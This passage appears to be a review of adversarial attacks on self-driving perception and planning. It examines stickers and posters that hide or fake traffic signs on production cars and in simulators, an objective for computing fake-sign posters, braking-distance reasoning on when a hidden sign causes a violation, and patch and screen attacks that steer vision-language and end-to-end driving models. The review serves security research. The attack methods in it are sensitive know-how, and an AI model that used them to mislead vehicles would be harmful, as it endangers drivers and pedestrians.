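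These checks show that the copies worked on the models used to compute them, but a transfer attack also has to work on other models. On the team's six public detectors, the copy of FTE hid the sign in 35.7% of frames on average, far below the 89.8% transfer rate in the original paper. The two papers used different target detectors, which may explain some of the difference, but the copy may also have lacked whatever made the original transfer well.

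Ma and colleagues, whose team included two of the researchers from the car trial, later tried to rebuild FTE for their own study but decided they could not compare its effectiveness fairly because the FTE paper left out key settings. FTE's failure on all four cars is therefore weak evidence against the earlier success on the 2021 car. That car may also have had a more vulnerable system, or the single successful run of each attack may have been lucky.

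The speed-limit results are weaker evidence about the published attacks than the stop-sign results are. Of the six earlier sticker and poster attacks that Wang and colleagues list, five had been tested physically only on stop signs. For the speed-limit tests, the team had to train its own surrogate models on a dataset of American signs. The 18 failures might be due to strong speed-limit recognition in the cars, but these attacks might also work less well on a plain white rectangle with a number on it.

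With only three runs per combination, chance could also have had a large effect on the results. An attack that hides the sign on one drive in three would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. But no combination succeeded on some runs and failed on others, which suggests that most of the 28 failed combinations had a success rate close to zero under these conditions. The two attacks that succeeded on all three runs could still have a true success rate well below 100%, since an attack that works on 70% of drives would succeed three times in a row about a third of the time.

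Three successes in three runs give an exact binomial 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 100%. Wang and colleagues write that they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because the three results never varied, but an exact binomial calculation doesn't need variation. Daylight limited the number of runs. Three runs past each of 14 signs, two of them unaltered, took more than two hours per car. The team estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely.

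More runs on the same roof would also leave dusk, rain and normal speeds untested, and hiding attacks may work more often at normal speeds.

### Fake signs on two production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on their cars. A press release from UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, gives a different impression by describing low-cost attacks that hide signs from some vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. It also quotes the lead author, Ningfei Wang, as saying that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The evidence for this claim was the team's formula and its tests on public detectors.

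In November 2025, Ma and colleagues reported a test of fake signs on real cars. Their attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The aim is a poster that people take for a logo or graffiti but a detector reports as a traffic sign. The computer adjusts the model's inputs to

minimise: [1 − similarity(picture, description)] + λ · average of max(0, τ − s)²

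Here s is the detector's score for the chosen sign in one of the boxes that best overlap the picture, and τ is the score at which the detector reports a sign. The second term is zero once all those boxes score at least τ. The first term uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text description. The description might ask for a painted ghost and omit the word "STOP", which steers the picture away from the lettering that people rely on. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

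The researchers tried DiffSign on two cars from unnamed leading brands. One could not read stop signs, so they tested one car with a fake 5 km/h speed limit poster and the other with a fake "Children Crossing" poster. They placed the posters straight ahead of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the car's display. The cars showed the fake sign in 97% of runs, which would mean one failure if there were 30 or 40 runs in total.

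This rate is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but a car's memory makes it easier to fake a sign than to hide one. DiffSign also seems to transfer unusually well. On a sunny day, six public detectors that the team had not used to compute the fake stop sign recognised it in 64% to 100% of frames at distances of up to 30 metres. Both facts would make a high success rate on cars more likely.

The account of the car trial omits the speed and distance at which the cars recognised the signs. A 5 km/h limit that the system detects only as the car passes the poster is a different hazard from one it detects 30 metres ahead.

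A more important gap is the lack of a comparison poster. To make a fake speed-limit sign, DiffSign can start from a picture of the real sign and replace the number with, for example, a robot. The result may keep the sign's round shape and red ring. When the team removed the text from stop signs in its tests, the detector's recognition rate was still 82%, but only 19% of people still recognised the sign. A car might therefore report a speed limit for any red ring with a drawing inside, even if the drawing wasn't computed to fool a detector.

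Digital tests suggest that the computation matters, since fewer than 1% of the pictures worked without the detector term. The published trial does not show whether this also holds for the two cars. Driving them past a picture of a robot in a red ring that was made without the computation would have settled this. Testing a poster from an older attack would have shown how much of the 97% was due to DiffSign and how much to the cars' memory.

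An ordinary-looking fake can fool some systems. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a test in which a drone projected a speed-limit sign onto a building beside a narrow university street. A Mobileye 630 Pro in a Renault Captur then changed the speed limit it reported to the driver from 30 to 90 km/h. A person who noticed the projection would also have read it as a speed limit. DiffSign disguises its fake, although 21% of the participants in the team's survey still took the picture for a real sign.

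### How the makers responded

After McAfee's test, Tesla and Mobileye thanked the researchers but announced no plans to fix the existing system, according to Fox Business' *Tesla Model S tricked into accelerating 50 mph by security researchers*. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes a company statement, apparently from Mobileye, that autonomous cars will supplement sensing with other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps. That plan may be sound for future cars, but it did not help the 2016 Teslas already on the road. McAfee did not consider the tape a serious risk to motorists.

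ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* reports that the same attack failed on newer versions of both Teslas. According to Fox Business, the McAfee researchers said that newer versions of the Model S had neither Mobileye cameras nor speed-limit recognition, so the failed attack doesn't show that Tesla had made its sign recognition more robust.

Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars and reported the two successful attacks to the maker of C2. They agreed with the companies to keep the cars anonymous, and Ma and colleagues hid the brands in their photographs. Anonymity gives a manufacturer time to fix a weakness before others exploit it. But drivers of the five listed models can't find out whether theirs is C2, and other researchers can't check whether a software update has fixed the weakness.

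## From a misread sign to a wrong manoeuvre

In most of the car trials, a successful attack only changed what the dashboard displayed. To cause a traffic violation, the error has to get past the tracking software and any memory of the sign, the car has to act on it, and it has to last until it is too late to brake. A stored map may contradict the misread sign. The planner, the software that sets the car's path and speed, may have other reasons to slow down, such as a vehicle crossing ahead. In most cars on sale, a driver can also read the sign.

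### How late a car can detect a stop sign

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and needs half a second to detect the sign, start a track and apply the brakes. The half second is an assumption. For the deceleration, Wang and colleagues give 3.4 metres per second squared as a safe value and 6 as the maximum.

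The car travels 6.7 metres before the brakes act, then needs another 26.4 metres to stop gently or 15 metres with full braking. It therefore has to detect the sign at least 33 metres before the stop line to stop gently, and at least 22 metres before the line to stop in time at all. If an attack hides the sign until the car is 15 metres from the line, the car crosses the line at about 20 mph even with full braking. At 35 mph, the two detection distances grow to 44 and 28 metres.

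A hiding attack therefore only has to work until the car is too close to stop at the sign. If the detector would normally find the sign from 40 metres, the attack has to hide it from a car at 30 mph for only the next 18 metres, or about 1.4 seconds. An attack that starts working closer to the sign is usually too late to matter. The patch that Wu and colleagues tested on a private road worked only within 12 metres, where a car at 30 mph should already be braking. The patch could still cause a violation if the car released its brakes when it lost the sign.

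### The map and the driver

A map that contains the stop sign gives the car a second source that stickers can't alter. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the two sources. If the car stops whenever either the camera or the map indicates a stop sign, a hiding attack works only at signs missing from the map, and even Tesla's newest maps lack some. Suppose the map contains 95% of stop signs and an attack hides a sign from the camera on 45% of drives. At a randomly chosen sign, the car would miss the stop on about 2% of drives. But an attacker can look for a newly installed sign that isn't on the map yet, where the rate would still be 45%.

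The same rule does not protect against a fake sign, because the camera alone can trigger a stop. A car that requires both sources to agree would ignore the fake sign, but also a real temporary sign at roadworks. Google's 2016 patent describes a system that checks whether an unmapped sign applies to the car, instead of following a fixed rule.

In a car that only displays signs, the driver does the braking and can usually still read the altered sign. A car that brakes by itself gives the driver less time to correct an error. In the 30 mph example, gentle braking should begin 26.4 metres from the line, and full braking has to begin by 15 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has 0.85 seconds to notice that it hasn't and press the pedal. A driver who reads the sign early and doesn't rely on the car has much longer.

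Running a stop sign also does not always lead to a crash, because the planner can still brake for a vehicle that other parts of the system detect. The rate of violations is therefore an upper limit on the rate of collisions that result from them.

### Hiding attacks in complete driving software

In 2023, Wang and colleagues measured how often a hidden stop sign leads to a violation. They printed signs with the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, moving the camera along the line a car would drive rather than straight towards the sign. They then applied the measured detection rates to a car in the SVL driving simulator. The car had a tracker, a lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

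On average over nine distance ranges, RP2 hid the sign from YOLO v2 71.2% of the time. FTE hid it from YOLO v3 53.3% of the time and from YOLO v5 41.0% of the time. SIB hid it from YOLO v3 53.1% of the time but from Faster R-CNN only 5.2% of the time. The researchers ran the simulated car ten times at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph, and counted a violation if it crossed the stop line. At the speeds where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, none of the attacks caused a violation.

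The high averages come largely from distances at which the detectors often missed even a clean sign. At the closer distances that mattered for braking, the detectors found the altered signs often enough for the system to keep tracking them. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLO v3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

However, the SIB result depends on the particular sign. In 2023 the team printed images supplied by SIB's inventors. It later rebuilt the attack, and that version hid the sign from YOLO v3 almost every time between 15 and 30 metres. At those rates, the simulated car would probably have run the stop sign at 30 mph.

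The result also depends on the car's tracker and braking settings. When the researchers varied both at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused no violations with hard braking. With gentle braking, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. A car that brakes gently has to start braking farther from the sign, where the attack works better.

### An attack designed around the braking distance

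Wang and colleagues traced the failures to the way attackers had computed their patterns. Earlier attacks had used expectation over transformation with every size of the sign equally likely. A car driving at constant speed produces a very different mixture. If a car approaches a sign of width L from distance D₀ at speed v, and its camera has focal length f and records η frames a second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign is s pixels wide is

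F(s) = (D₀ − f·L/s) · η/v

The rate at which this number grows with s shows how common each size is:

dF/ds = η·f·L/(v·s²)

A sign 50 pixels wide is four times as common as one 100 pixels wide. Sampling sign widths evenly therefore gives too much weight to large, close views, which occur in few frames and come too late to affect the stop.

The redesigned attack, SysAdv, samples each sign size s in proportion to 1/s². It also leaves out distances at which the car can no longer stop and those at which the detector would rarely find even an unaltered sign. Narrowing the range of sizes can make an attack far more effective. In a test entirely in simulation, an RP2 pattern computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign 81.1% of the time between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 1.0% for a pattern computed for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide.

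The researchers printed the redesigned signs, filmed them and ran the simulation again. The table shows the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
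| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 70%. Changing only the sampling weights raised it to 20%, and changing only the range raised it to 28%. The success rate over all distances rose much less, for example from 71.2% to 87.8% for RP2. In the range that mattered for braking, RP2's success rate rose from 33.1% to 84.6%.

FTE worked better at higher speeds because the car had to decide farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. At 25 mph on YOLO v5, the redesigned attack still failed in every run until the researchers added a term that favours smoother patterns, which raised its success rate to the 10% in the table.

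These are white-box attacks, and the simulated car evidently had no map of stop signs as a backup. But the results show that complete driving software does not always neutralise attacks on its detector.

In another counterexample from the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested a T-shirt pattern meant to hide a pedestrian. The original version, designed without regard to the system, already led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so some of the collisions in the 47% may have happened because the detectors find pedestrians too late anyway.

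Fake signs can also change how a simulated car drives. Ma and colleagues placed DiffSign posters in a complete driving simulation, and the car stopped for the fake stop sign in every trial. It never stopped for posters made with older methods, even though the SIB poster had been computed for YOLO v3, the detector the car used.

### Pedestrians with a flower on their shirts

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a car in the CARLA driving simulator stop for pedestrians wearing images that resemble a stop sign. SimLingo, which drove the car, processes camera images with a language model and plans the car's path without a separate sign classifier. The researchers hid an adversarial pattern, computed on YOLO v5, in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on the pedestrians' shirts. They removed the stop sign from a junction and placed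 the pedestrians beside the road.

When one pedestrian stood still in a shirt with the flower image, a stop sign appeared in SimLingo's text output an average of 18.2 times per run, versus 10.1 with a plain shirt. But the car never stopped for a stop sign in ten runs, and it didn't stop for one when the pedestrian walked alongside either. The image was probably too small, because the attack worked when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the flower was as big as a real stop sign.

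The researchers then split the picture between two pedestrians, who lined up so that the halves formed one image from the camera's position. The car still never stopped when the pedestrians stood in place. When they walked at about the car's speed, and so stayed in view longer, the car stopped in five of ten runs. The researchers suggest that repeated stop-sign readings slowed the car before it reached the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

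The controls make it doubtful that the adversarial pattern caused the car to stop. With the plain flower split between two walking pedestrians, the car stopped in three of ten runs, and with ordinary shirts it stopped in one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03 when two walking pedestrians with the pattern are compared with one. Comparing the two pedestrians with the pattern to two with the plain flower gives 0.65, and comparing them to two in ordinary shirts gives 0.14. The experiment is therefore better evidence that size and time in view matter than that the pattern does.

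The junction may also have helped the attack. Even with no sign and no pedestrians, SimLingo reported a stop sign there about six times per run, presumably because it had learned to associate junctions with stop signs. The same image might have less effect beside an open stretch of road.

### Steering errors on small vehicles

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports tests of attacks on small robot vehicles driving at one to two metres per second. A neural network converted each camera image into a point on the road ahead, and a controller steered toward it. Each run began with five seconds of normal driving, followed by eight seconds under attack.

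The only physical attack used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track. It changed the steering value by an average of 0.274, compared with a normal variation of 0.018. The fast gradient sign method had almost the same effect, at 0.272, but the researchers applied it to the images inside the vehicle's software. An iterative version of the method reached 0.419, but computing it on board cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so some of the steering error may have come from the delay.

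The tests show that an altered image can affect a moving vehicle's steering command within seconds, but not whether a sticker on a sign could do the same. The vehicles didn't read signs, and the researchers didn't measure how far the vehicles strayed from their path.

### Models that turn images into a path

An end-to-end driving model takes camera images, and often the car's speed and route, and outputs a trajectory, which is a series of points for the car to drive through. The model may use a stop sign to choose the trajectory without labelling it as a stop sign. An attacker can therefore try to cause a bad trajectory directly, and the altered object does not have to be a sign.

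Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three vision-language models, which describe the scene and recommend an action in words. In the CARLA driving simulator, they put one computed poster on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing, meant to make the models recommend accelerating toward the pedestrian. They put another on a billboard beside a motorway, meant to make the models recommend turning right into a barrier. The attack needed only the models' answers to about 6,000 queries per poster, not access to their weights.

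The models recommended the chosen unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. These are per-frame recommendation rates, not crash rates. Fernandez and colleagues argue that combining three to five frames would not help, because the errors lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive samples taken half a second apart. But at the stated 85 km/h, a car passes a billboard visible from 80 metres in 3.4 seconds, enough time for only about seven samples. The longest average, 7.8 samples on the motorway, is therefore possible only if the car slowed down.

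*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that score a fixed set of possible trajectories and choose the highest-scoring one. The planners tested had no later check that the chosen trajectory was safe. The attack, DERAIL, changes the scores so that a dangerous trajectory gets the highest score. With faint changes to the front camera's image, it raised the collision rates of four planners from 1–11% to 26–51%.

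Bouzidi and colleagues also tested patches that they call physical but pasted digitally onto nearby vehicles in recorded scenes. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planner's path led to a collision for which it was at fault.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
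| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The collision rates are more informative than the paper's "attack success rate", which is 42% to 55% even for the random patch. The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users don't react to the planned path. According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), NAVSIM's combined score doesn't capture even basic compliance with traffic rules. The results therefore don't show whether a patch could make these planners run a stop sign. *AD²* (2026), another study of attacks on end-to-end driving, is more useful for that question because it counts stop-sign and red-light violations separately from collisions.

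Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did test complete drives in *Beyond Crash*. Their attack, JackZebra, uses a car with a screen on its rear that stays about 12 metres ahead of the victim. A camera tracks the victim's movements, and software chooses among patterns computed to make the victim steer left, steer right or go straight on. In the CARLA simulator, the attack diverted the driving model SimLingo to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. It also diverted TCP, a smaller model without a language component, on 34 of 39.

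This is strong evidence that an attack can influence many successive decisions, at least in simulation. However, Sun and colleagues don't report how often the victim would have followed the same car if that car's screen had been blank, so some of the diversions may have come from following the vehicle ahead rather than from the attack.

The diverted car also failed to stop correctly at two of five stop signs, compared with none of five in normal driving. In both cases it stopped behind the lead car but didn't stop again when it reached the line. The screen was off at stop signs, so these failures look more like a side effect of driving close behind another car than like misread signs.

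In a small indoor test, Sun and colleagues attached a phone to a model car to display the patterns and had another model car follow it. The following car's steering averaged about 1 degree without a pattern, 20.5 degrees to the left with the left-turn pattern and 13.1 degrees to the right with the right-turn pattern. The test confirms that a camera can pick up the patterns from a real screen, but it didn't involve junctions or road signs.

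### Which obstacles remain

End-to-end models remove several obstacles to attacks that use an altered stop sign. They have no separate cropping step that can cut off part of the pattern, and no separate classifier for which the attacker must compute the pattern. The attack doesn't have to produce a wrong label such as "speed limit", and it may not have to defeat a tracker with fixed rules for starting and deleting tracks. The planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested chose the highest-scoring path without any further check.

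The camera still has to record the pattern from far enough away, in whatever light and weather the car meets. JackZebra completed its route in 11 of 14 simulated weather and lighting conditions, but failed in heavy rain and when a low sun reflected off the lead car. An attacker without the model's weights also needs a pattern computed on one model to work on another. Sun and colleagues computed patterns on one version of TCP and tried them on two others, which followed the attacker's route for 79% to 100% of its length. Those versions are probably much more alike than two competing carmakers' models.

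An end-to-end car also replans its path many times a second, so a brief error may have no lasting effect. The two pedestrians had to keep pace with the car, and JackZebra had to keep adjusting its screen. A sticker on a fixed sign can't move with the car or change its appearance. But a single error near the last point for braking may be enough to make even an end-to-end car miss a stop, since the stopping distance is the same whatever model controls the brakes.

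Developers can also add checks around an end-to-end model. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest a safety filter between the scores and the chosen trajectory. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing camera data with maps, satellite positioning and motion-sensor readings, but neither team tested its proposal.

A hiding attack on such a model also works only if the model stops for an unaltered sign, and many do not. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested 27 driving agents in CARLA and found that only SimLingo reliably stopped when a stop sign was present and drove on when there was none. They suspect that the others learned to give stop signs low priority because the competition they were built for only lightly penalises running one.
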